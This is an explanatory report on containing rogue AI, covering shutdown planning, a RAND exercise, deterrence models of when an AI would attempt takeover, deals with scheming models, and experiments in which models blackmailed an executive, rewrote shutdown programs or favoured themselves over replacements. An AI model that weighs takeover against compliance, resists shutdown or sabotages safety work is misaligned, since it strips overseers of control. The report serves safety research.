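| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI system | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks |

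The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so a wrong guess about who was responsible for the attack might rule out the right response. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

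Participants also found they lacked much of what they needed. All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but the government had no good way to do this, and participants weren't sure which machines were vulnerable. Any shutdown would need help from the companies, some of them abroad, that made and ran the machines. Participants also asked for people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, a way to attack it, and backups for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that it would need communications that the AI agents had not compromised.

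All four groups wanted a private channel with China for discussing rogue AI. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 could partly meet this need.

Participants disagreed about what the public should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that civilians could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

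An exercise like this is good at exposing missing plans and equipment, because experienced people soon notice when they can't do what they want. It can't show how likely such an attack is, or whether any of the responses would work. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so nothing participants did in the first turn could stop the AI agents from spreading by the second. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but that was largely because the scenario had already put the agents all over the world. The scenario also left the attacker unidentified in the first turn, which made participants likely to emphasise attribution.

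Real leaders might also be more cautious than the participants, because real people would die if the leaders were wrong. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only 7 were current or former top officials. One group had nine junior analysts and no top officials.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare society for the harm that containment would do. Leaders who expect a shutdown to kill millions may refuse to order it, or wait until it is too late. Reserves of food, medicine and power would lower the death toll. That would make leaders more willing to act, and might make an AI system less likely to risk an attempt.

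Suppose, using invented figures, that a national shutdown would kill 10 million people, that a rogue AI system would kill 100 million if nobody stopped it, and that the shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping it. The shutdown would then save lives on average only if the probability that the threat is real is above 20%, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 million is 10 million. If reserves cut deaths from the shutdown to 2 million, this threshold falls to 4%.

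Food is probably the easiest place to start. Researchers have studied how to feed people after global disasters, although Gruetzemacher says no country has acted on their findings. Modern supply chains depend so heavily on computers that an outage of several days could cause severe shortages, even if farms and warehouses were full. Paper records and a simple plan for sending food to each town might therefore save as many lives as a larger stockpile.

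Medicine and power are harder. Some drugs spoil without refrigeration, and many drug factories rely on ingredients from abroad. Losing heating in cold weather can kill people. In February 2021, a winter storm left millions of Texans without electricity, many of them for days, and state officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The rest of the country could still send help, which would be much harder during a national shutdown.

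Reserves also have to work together. A hospital's generator stops when its fuel runs out, and a filling station can't pump more fuel without electricity. Governments would find gaps like this by rehearsing a shutdown in one town or region. Much of the preparation would be worth doing anyway, because it would also help after storms, wars and ordinary cyberattacks.

### False alarms

Making a shutdown easier to order also makes it easier to order by mistake. Leaders in the example who acted when they were 4% sure the threat was real would be responding to a false alarm 24 times out of 25. Acting might still be the right choice on average, but after a needless shutdown that killed 2 million people, the public would probably never allow another.

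Automatic shutdowns raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If 1,000 data centres each had a circuit breaker that tripped by mistake once in ten years, there would be about two false alarms a week. Companies could probably tolerate that if each shutdown lasted an hour. A single national breaker with the same error rate would needlessly shut down the whole country once a decade. For this reason, Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2.

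A badly designed circuit breaker can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. China introduced one for its stock markets in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before it halted trading.

OpenAI has chosen a compromise between automatic and human control. When its monitoring system reports that an AI agent seems to be doing something dangerous, staff must pause the agent's activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI introduced the rule after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But developers usually know what to look for after an incident, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one.

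Monitors also miss attacks. Scribner reports that when Anthropic ran AI monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 in all ten. More sensitive monitors would catch more attacks, but they would usually raise more false alarms too.

Officials also need to agree on what counts as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions could lead people to raise false alarms over minor incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Read literally, this could cover many ordinary software faults, so the department would also need a way to judge how serious the danger was.

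### Abuse of emergency powers

A government that can shut down networks or AI systems in an emergency can also misuse that power. During protests in January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off almost all of the country's internet access for about five days. An American president could in principle declare an AI emergency to silence critics or punish a company, and outsiders might be unable to check the claim if the evidence was secret. Participants in two runs of the RAND exercise raised civil rights concerns when they discussed building shutdown switches into large numbers of products.

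Requiring a court or legislature to review each order soon afterwards would help, as would letting independent experts see the evidence. Time limits are harder to set, because a limit of a few hours suits a circuit breaker, but containment of an adversary may have to last until people have removed the system. A legislature could vote every week or two on whether to renew the order, so that it would not lapse automatically during a crisis or stay in force because nobody had cancelled it.

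Strict safeguards also delay a shutdown. An order that needs three signatures and a judge's approval is hard to abuse, but might come too late. The approval required should therefore depend on how much the order would shut down. One official might be allowed to pause a single data centre for a day, while a national blackout would need the highest political authority.

### Cooperation across borders

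No government could shut down a system running in many countries by acting only within its own borders. Gruetzemacher says a country facing a major incident would need other countries to cooperate, or would have to be willing to violate their sovereignty. Bombing a data centre on foreign soil could start a war, so most of the useful work is making agreements in advance.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that 20 countries have to act on the same day, and that each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 act is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If prior agreements and rehearsals raise each country's chance to 99%, the overall chance rises to about 82%. Partial success would still help, because every data centre that closes leaves the AI system with less computing power.

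Governments may still hesitate to shut down their own networks, because a country that does so suffers the disruption immediately, while others share the benefit. It may also fear that a rival will exploit its weakness, and participants in the RAND exercise asked for ways to deter this. Agreements would be more credible if countries shut down similar amounts of infrastructure at the same time and could check that the others had done so.

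Licensed computer chips might make coordination easier. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that stop working without valid authorisation. Governments could then withhold computing power without sending anyone to a data centre. But every country with advanced chips would need to take part. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept chips that the other could switch off, so the two might have to share control of the licences.

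### Recovery

Gruetzemacher points out that if people contain an AI system but lift the restrictions and reconnect everything before removing it, they are back where they started. The shutdown does more harm each day the removal takes, so leaders would come under great pressure to end it early.

Services could be restored in stages, beginning with those that people need most. For example, electricity and heating might come back while computer networks stay off. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until engineers have checked them. Replacing all the network and computing equipment would give people almost complete confidence that the AI system was gone, but it would cost so much that Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would do it except after a disaster that had nearly destroyed humanity.

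Restarting a whole country's power supply is also difficult. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that don't and reconnect the grid piece by piece. Spain and Portugal restored almost all of their supply within a day of the April 2025 blackout, but they had help from the French and Moroccan grids. Recovery would take longer if a country's neighbours had also shut down.

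Gruetzemacher judges a recovery by its speed, but also by whether it restores accountable government and leaves people free to change course later. By this standard, a country that restored electricity in a week but left emergency powers in the hands of a few officials would not have fully recovered.

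## Would the prospect of containment or replacement deter an AI system or hasten an attempt?

The prospect of containment should make an AI system less willing to attempt a takeover, because the attempt is more likely to fail. But a system that expects to be replaced may be more willing, because it will soon lose its influence anyway and so gains less by behaving well. Most powerful AI systems are likely to face both prospects, since developers release new models every few months.

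### When an attempt is worth making

Carlsmith compares an AI system's best plan for seeking power with its compliant option. In one example, an employee could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Whether she does so depends on her chance of getting away with it, how much she would want the money if she had to live on the run, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad failure would be, and how happy she is in her job.

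The same five considerations apply to an AI system. Let p be the chance that its attempt succeeds, S the value of success, F the value of failure, M its dislike of the means, and C the value of the compliant option. The attempt is worth making when:

pS + (1 − p)F − M > C

Each value reflects the system's own goals, so a system with strange goals might highly value something people find worthless.

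Most of these terms stop mattering if the system has a decisive strategic advantage, because success is then almost certain, which puts p close to 1 and the failure term close to 0. Carlsmith argues that M also matters much less, because a system with many paths to power can probably find one that it doesn't mind taking. The condition becomes roughly S > C, so the system only has to slightly prefer ruling the world to its best alternative. If S is 21, C is 20, and F and M are both 0, an attempt that is certain to succeed is worth 21, which is better than complying. With a 90% chance of success, the attempt is worth only 18.9, and the system does better by complying.

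For weaker systems, it is therefore not enough to argue that power would be useful. Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, a system will reliably try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one. One assumption, which amounts to setting M at zero, is that the system cares only about results and not about whether it has interfered with its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner asks. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request.

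Thorstad also points out that an AI system may have several goals. Staying in operation would help with almost any of them, but a catastrophe would badly damage many of them, such as human welfare. Someone who expects an attempt has to explain why the system would care so little about the goals that a catastrophe would damage.

The inequality only applies to systems that plan. According to Carlsmith, such a system would have to consider seeking power, follow its plan through, and care about results far enough ahead to make use of the power. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might have no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. One that has to grow a company over five years would have plenty of time.

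Developers can try to change an AI system's goals, what it can do, or both. Societies use both approaches to prevent crime, teaching children that it is wrong and making it difficult, and neither approach has to work perfectly.

### An example with numbers

Suppose success is worth 100 to an AI system, failure is worth 0, and compliance is worth 20. The system doesn't mind the means, so M is 0. (All the values in this section are invented.)

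| Situation | Chance of success | Value of an attempt | Value of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | 30% | 30 | 20 | Attempt |
| Hardening halves the chance | 15% | 15 | 20 | Comply |
| The system also expects replacement | 15% | 15 | 5 | Attempt |
| Further hardening | 4% | 4 | 5 | Comply |

Hardening defences deters the system from making an attempt, even though its goals stay the same. If it then expects to be replaced, it goes back to choosing an attempt, even though the defences are just as strong. Defenders can deter the system by keeping its chance of success below 20% if it doesn't expect replacement, but they have to keep that chance below 5% once it does.

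Whether an AI system makes an attempt also depends on how much worse failure would be than compliance. Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, and it expects to be replaced whether it complies or tries and fails, with either outcome worth 5. An attempt with a 1% chance of success is then worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, compared with 5 for compliance. When failure is no worse than compliance, any chance of success is worth taking unless the system dislikes the means. Defences can still stop the attempt, but neither they nor the threat of shutdown will deter such a system, because it expects to lose its position anyway.

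### When defences deter

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience can deter an AI system by making a takeover harder to plan and less certain to succeed. Resilience deters the system only if it expects leaders to order a shutdown despite the deaths the shutdown would cause.

For example, suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success if leaders hesitate to order a shutdown and a 10% chance if they order it promptly. A system that thinks both responses are equally likely would put its overall chance at 30%. If reserves of food and medicine made a shutdown less deadly, and the system therefore put the chance of hesitation at only one in eight, its overall chance would be 15%. The reserves could therefore deter this system as much as hardening that halved its chance of success.

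Expected replacement may instead hasten an attempt, as Gruetzemacher also suggests, because the successor might be better aligned and therefore less likely to achieve the old system's goals.

Resilience deters an AI system that would lose something valuable if its attempt failed. The prospect of replacement hastens an attempt when it leaves the system with little to lose but still a chance of success worth taking. The same system could therefore be deterred for most of its working life and become dangerous in the last few weeks before it is replaced.

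Developers could respond by restricting what a model can do before they retire it. Many companies cancel employees' computer access before dismissing them, for much the same reason. But a model might be able to estimate when it will be replaced from how long earlier models lasted, so developers might have to restrict it well before any announcement.

Deterrence also depends on what the system believes. A secret defence can't discourage an attempt, even if it can defeat one, and an overconfident system might go ahead with a 2% chance of success because it thinks the chance is 30%. Gruetzemacher notes that deterrence doesn't prevent accidental loss of control, where no AI system is deciding whether to try.

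### Acting now or waiting

An AI system can also wait until it is stronger. Suppose its chance of success is 10% now and will be 40% next year, but it will have no chance if it is replaced or its goals are changed before then. Waiting is better only if it has more than a 25% chance of surviving the year with its goals unchanged, because 25% of 40% is 10%.

Hardening that halves the system's chance of success, from 10% to 5% now and from 40% to 20% next year, leaves this threshold at 25%. The system is less likely to succeed but has no more reason to wait. If its chance now is still 10% and it expects better defences to cut next year's chance to 8%, waiting is worse than acting now, even if it is sure to survive until then. A government that announces a major security upgrade a year in advance could therefore encourage an earlier attempt. However, the system has no reason to act now if complying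 is worth more than 10.

Rival AI systems have a similar effect. If four equally strong rivals with different goals appeared within the year, a 40% chance that AI systems would defeat people might mean only an 8% chance that this system would end up in control, compared with 10% now.

The forum post *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes a hypothetical model that has just finished its first stage of training. Its developers are about to train it further, which may change its goals, and a competitor may be training another powerful model. The model also can't be sure it is the first of its kind. The post concludes that such a system might do best to attempt a takeover immediately, even if the attempt would very probably fail.

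A failed attempt could warn people in time to prevent a more dangerous one. But they might get no warning if a misaligned AI system expected later systems to share some of its goals. Suppose it values acting now at 10 and the future its successors would create at 15. Waiting is worth at least 15 to it, whatever its chance of survival, so it will not act now. It might stay quiet so that people keep building AI systems that are also misaligned.

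The same post points out that slowing down training would give each system longer to plan and act before a competitor arrives. This is a reason to improve security during a slowdown, but a weak argument against slowing down, since defenders would have more time too.

The argument for early attempts assumes that the system has stable goals and cares about keeping them. A model whose goals vary from one prompt to the next might have to complete its plan within a single conversation. Early systems may also judge the timing badly, so that some act too soon and others wait too long. Or a system might try something much less drastic, such as urging its developers to stop training because the next model might be dangerous. The warning could be true even if the system did not mention that it wanted to avoid being changed.

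### Would an AI system build its own successor?

An AI system might delay an attempt so that it can first make itself more capable. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it would often have good reasons not to improve itself. Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The second AI starts taking apart the first AI's computers for their steel. The first AI faces the same problem as people who build powerful AI, because it has made something stronger than itself with a different goal.

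Copying its own goal into the new system may not help. If the first AI values only the paper clips it makes itself, an exact copy of that goal would make the second AI value only its own paper clips. The two would then compete for metal, and the more capable one would probably win. An AI that improved itself by changing its own code could also end up with different goals.

The outcome depends on the order in which AI systems become able to improve themselves, understand the danger of doing so, and align a successor. If a system can improve itself before it understands the danger, it may go ahead. If it understands the danger before it can align a successor, it has a reason to stop. Salib thinks the second order is more likely, because people with ordinary intelligence can see the danger but have not solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly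 human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". AI systems might also be better than people at agreeing to avoid an arms race.

So far, AI systems have helped build their successors, for example by writing most of Anthropic's code. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because current models may not have lasting goals that would give them a reason to object. A capable system might also find a way to design a successor that serves its own goals, as Agent-4 does with Agent-5 in *AI 2027*.

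If Salib is right, AI systems would gain power more slowly, and waiting would be less attractive to them. But people could still build a successor even if a system refused to, and its fear of being replaced could lead it to sabotage their research or attempt a takeover before they finish.

### Could trade be better than conquest?

An AI system might do well without taking over. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* (2024), Barnett expects misaligned AI systems to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their work for property. Trade can benefit both sides, so people might gain even if the systems didn't share human values. Barnett compares such systems to genetically engineered people, who might become smarter than everyone else but would probably still work within existing institutions.

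Barnett expects C in the inequality to be high. This seems reasonable for a system with modest goals, but much less so for one that always values additional resources. Suppose a system values resources in direct proportion to their amount, and could earn 1% of the world's resources by working or gain all of them by taking over. If failure leaves it with nothing, any chance of success above 1% makes an attempt worthwhile.

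*AGI and war*, another forum post, argues that trade beats conquest today largely because people are the most valuable part of the economy. An invader who kills the population destroys most of what was worth taking, and people are hard to control by force. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, an AI system might gain little by keeping people alive as trading partners. It would then have less reason to compromise, especially once it no longer needed human help.

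Barnett also expects that no single AI system will be strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise. If this is wrong, a large income might not be enough to keep the strongest system peaceful. And AI systems can't currently own property in their own right, so much of what they would gain by complying in Barnett's scenario depends on laws that don't exist yet. Passing those laws would give AI systems a better alternative to conquest, but it would also make it easier for them to gain power by economic means.

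An AI system and humanity might fail to reach an agreement even if both would benefit from one. *Will AI and humanity go to war* applies a bargaining model of war to AI systems with broadly human abilities. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of winning a conflict over 100 units of resources, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. On average, fighting would leave the AI system with 20 units and people with 60, so both would do better under any settlement that gives the AI system between 20 and 40 units and people the rest.

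This range disappears if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. An AI system that puts its chance of winning at 60% will demand at least 50, while people who put that chance at 10% will offer no more than 20. According to the paper, such disagreements would be especially likely between people and AI systems, because AI abilities are hard to measure and people can't easily tell how a model reaches its decisions. Each side may also doubt that the other will keep its word. If an AI system is getting stronger every month, people may expect it to break any agreement as soon as it can win outright.

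### How models react to shutdown and replacement

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI models resist shutdown or replacement. In one test by Anthropic, AI models each worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts that several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had left the models no other way to achieve their assigned goals.

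Realism matters a great deal in a test like this. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Models may behave worse when they think the consequences are real, or a model that has noticed the artificial set-up may interpret the exercise differently.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a simpler test. They asked models to solve a list of maths problems, then warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering questions. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

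A later version of the study covered 13 models. Thorstad reports that, without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers said that the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* instead gives a figure of about 90% for Grok 4 with the strengthened instruction. The two figures may come from different versions of the prompt. Either way, no single percentage is a reliable measure of a model's general tendency to resist.

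The evidence about replacement is mixed. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which is consistent with the prospect of a permanent end making them more willing to disobey. But when Google DeepMind researchers told three leading models that the shutdown would wipe them so that a more capable system could replace them, the resistance disappeared. If self-preservation had been the main cause of the resistance, this message should have increased it. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained exactly how to comply, so at least some of what Palisade saw seems to have come from unclear or conflicting instructions.

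Thorstad also points out that finishing a list of maths problems could not cause a catastrophe, that the study used a single task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Thorstad concludes that the study is good evidence that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but weak evidence that they would do so when their actions threatened humanity.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether to replace the old system with the new one. The new system's average score was always higher, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model judged the same case twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system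 but replacing it when it played the new one.

| Model | Cases in which it favoured itself in both roles |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. When playing the old system, they often raised drawbacks that the prompt had not mentioned, such as the risk of switching, but they dismissed those drawbacks when playing the new one. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 points better, which made either choice easier to defend. It was weaker when models had more time to reason. For example, a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason favoured itself in 33.2% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the standard version.

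A model in this test might just be playing the role it was given. It also only made a recommendation and did nothing to prevent its replacement. The bias could still matter if a company asked its AI system whether to upgrade, because the advice would depend on which system gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate suggests that capable models don't have to behave this way.

Training can also teach a model to argue for its own preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to value their own continued operation. An AI interviewer questioned each model for up to eight turns in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a separate AI judge scored its answers from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 because the model argued clearly for its own preservation, although it neither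 refused to cooperate nor deceived anyone. Models could therefore learn arguments against shutdown from their training examples without first reasoning that survival would help them achieve other goals.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (September 2026) tested whether activation steering could shift a small Qwen model towards accepting shutdown without changing its answers to unrelated questions. The model had to choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper warns that choosing "keep" does not demonstrate a motive or intention to survive.

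The experiments make it hard to rule out resistance, but they don't show that any model weighs a takeover attempt against complying. Most of them involve a short task or a single choice, so a model's long-term goals may have little effect. The leading models in these studies are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models may be harder to test, since some more often recognise that they are being tested.

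### Preserving retired models

Developers could make replacement less final. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. One reason was that some Claude models had tried to avoid shutdown in tests.

Preservation might deter a system that cares about its own survival. In the worked example, suppose the prospect of being stored, and perhaps run again one day, raises the value of compliance from 5 to 16, which is more than the 15 an attempt is worth. But a system that wants to change the world gains almost nothing from being stored while a successor pursues different goals, so compliance would still be worth about 5 to it.

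The study by Migliarini and colleagues offers some indirect support for emphasising continuity. Models were less biased against a replacement when the prompt presented it as a continuation of themselves, and more biased when the prompt presented it as a competitor. Developers can't rely on this if the successor has different goals, because a capable system may notice.

Storing an old model is cheap compared with keeping it in service, and developers can still retire a model they no longer trust. But they have to protect the stored copies from theft, including copies of any model that turns out to be dangerous. The promise to keep them also lasts only as long as the company does, so a model that expected its developer to go bankrupt would have less reason to value it.

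### Offering AI systems a deal

Some researchers want to go further and pay misaligned AI systems to cooperate. One advocate says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." A deal makes cooperating more attractive to the system, but only to the extent that the system believes the promise.

Suppose the system expecting replacement has a 15% chance of taking over, so an attempt is worth 15. People offer it something worth 20 in return for complying. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that they will keep their promise, and expects to end up with 5 if they don't, compliance is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5, slightly more than an attempt. If it thinks the chance is only 30%, they have to offer something worth 40 to make compliance worth the same.

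Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) focuses on schemers (misaligned AI systems that strategically hide their goals) with less than about a 1% chance of gaining lasting power. In its example, an AI called CoCo-Q helps a company with its research in 2028. It is too weak to take over, so it behaves well most of the time and sabotages safety work undetected. The company then deploys a more capable misaligned system, which eventually leads to a takeover.

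A deal with CoCo-Q would have been meant to teach the company about the danger before the next system arrived. The company didn't need a deal to deter CoCo-Q, which would probably never have attempted a takeover. In return for payment, CoCo-Q might have revealed that it was misaligned, stopped its sabotage or reported security flaws. Its alternatives were poor, because a more powerful successor might succeed in a takeover but have different goals, and CoCo-Q couldn't easily make a secret agreement with a system that didn't exist yet.

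AI systems can't enforce contracts in court, so Redwood Research suggests paying the money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The foundation would hold most of it until people could better check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then choose how to spend it, within the law and without endangering people. The AI would need to trust the trustees, but not the company that wanted to replace it.

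Redwood Research regards credibility as the main obstacle to making deals with AI systems. Companies could build credibility by making small deals first and paying promptly, but their experiments could undermine it. Realistic tests often put a model in a fictional situation, and developers sometimes train models on false information to see how they react. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect that an offer of payment is another test.

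*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats other obstacles as equally important. A company has no authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's future, and governments might object to private negotiations with a dangerous system. People also need to know whether the AI has kept its promise. They can immediately check a security flaw the AI reports, but they may not be able to tell for years whether it has stopped sabotaging research. The essay therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify quickly.

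Some models might claim to be misaligned just because someone offers money. Redwood Research suggests paying only those that really were scheming and could provide useful help. A system might also exaggerate its power to get better terms. If it could spend the money however it liked, it could use it to prepare a takeover attempt.

Deals would be easier if AI systems preferred a safe gain to a gamble. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training systems to take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. Suppose such a system values resources at the square root of their amount. A 15% chance of gaining 100 units through a takeover attempt is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to it, while a certain 5 units for complying is worth about 2.2. It would therefore comply without a larger offer, even if it expected to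 be replaced. But developers who fail to give a system the goals they intended may also fail to make it cautious in the way they intended.

Takeoff speed may determine whether there is time to make deals with AI systems. If AI improves gradually, people may have months in which a system is strong enough to be worth making a deal with and weak enough to accept one. If it improves in one large jump, the last system before the jump may be so easy to control that nobody sees a reason to offer it a deal, and the first system after the jump may want more than anyone can credibly offer.

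## Can defences be ready in time, and can AI systems be trusted to run them?

Food reserves, shutdown agreements and safer robots could take years to put in place, while AI companies release new models every few months. Defenders could move faster by giving much of the work to AI, but they would then depend on the same kind of system they were guarding against.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

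*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between changing AI and changing the society around it. Developers can limit what AI systems can do or who can use them, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests. "Adaptation" means adjusting the rest of society so that the same AI does less harm. Climate policy similarly divides into cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

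Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on AI itself to become less effective as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually individuals.

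Adaptation can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. If a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can avoid some attacks by keeping contact details private, and defend against the rest by training staff to recognise suspicious messages. If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones can make the stolen files less useful. Screening DNA orders helps people avoid an attack, dividing up a network helps them defend against one, and food reserves help remedy the effects.

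### Loss of control to AI decision-makers

Bernardi and colleagues apply this framework to gradual dependence on AI, in which AI systems take over from company directors, government officials and military commanders. People may eventually find the systems' work so hard to check that they need AI auditors too.

| Stage | What happens | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Institutions rely on AI for more and more decisions | Avoid: keep AI out of some high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy |
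| Initial harm | AI makes high-stakes decisions without effective human oversight | Defend: require human approval, audit decisions before acting on them, protect whistleblowers |
| Impact | AI makes harmful decisions, and people may lose control permanently | Remedy: let agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers, and share reports of incidents |

An electricity company might want AI to decide which areas lose power during a shortage. A regulator could make the company test the AI alongside its engineers for a year, then require an engineer to approve any power cut that affects a hospital. The regulator could also keep the authority to order the AI's removal, but this would work only if the company still had engineers who could make these decisions themselves.

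Bernardi and colleagues compare such a test period to the trials that regulators require for new medicines. The comparison is imperfect because some AI models, unlike medicines, can recognise a test and may behave differently afterwards. Regulators would therefore have to keep checking the AI after approving it. Bernardi and colleagues offer these responses as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work.

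### Assessing, acting and learning

Society would have to adapt repeatedly, because AI keeps changing. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people assess the risks, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. A country with large reserves but no way to learn from incidents would not be very resilient by their definition.

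Risk assessment has to cover the country as well as the AI, since the same model could do much more damage where hospitals have no backups. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using indicators to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience, partly because tests of a model alone are a poor guide to its real-world risk.

The cycle of identifying a risk, responding to it and checking whether the response worked can be very slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI's part in causing harm is often harder to trace. Officials may not know about a risk, may lack the money and staff to respond, or may need other countries to act with them. If each cycle takes two years and a company releases a new model every four months, the company will have released six more models by the time anyone knows whether the response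 to the first one worked.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing new models in stages to give society more time to adapt. A delay matters most when the harm is irreversible, because people then can't learn from the failure and do better next time.

### How much time is there?

On November 10, 2026, two groups of researchers published very different views of how quickly AI will change society. One was the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

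Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their forecasts could change again, since less than three months earlier even the most aggressive one gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

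Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's abilities to improve quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up the discovery of medicines, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a better way to test them. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences.

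Both groups could be right, because one is mostly forecasting what AI will be able to do and the other how fast society will change as a result. Slow institutions would protect people from some routes to power but not others. An AI system can gain power through dependence only as fast as organisations adopt it. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Slow institutions would also delay defences, since a hospital that wants to use AI to defend its network has to wait for its own managers.

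### What to spend money on now

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, defences that take more than about a year to prepare may arrive too late. Lifland and colleagues therefore want developers to pause or substantially slow their work, ideally across the whole industry, followed by an international agreement. Money for defence would go mainly to measures that could be ready quickly, such as software fixes and emergency communications. A detailed response plan might also take only months. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted one in place before any crisis. Kapoor and colleagues' view gives more support to slower work, such as reforming regulators and strengthening hospitals, schools and power companies.

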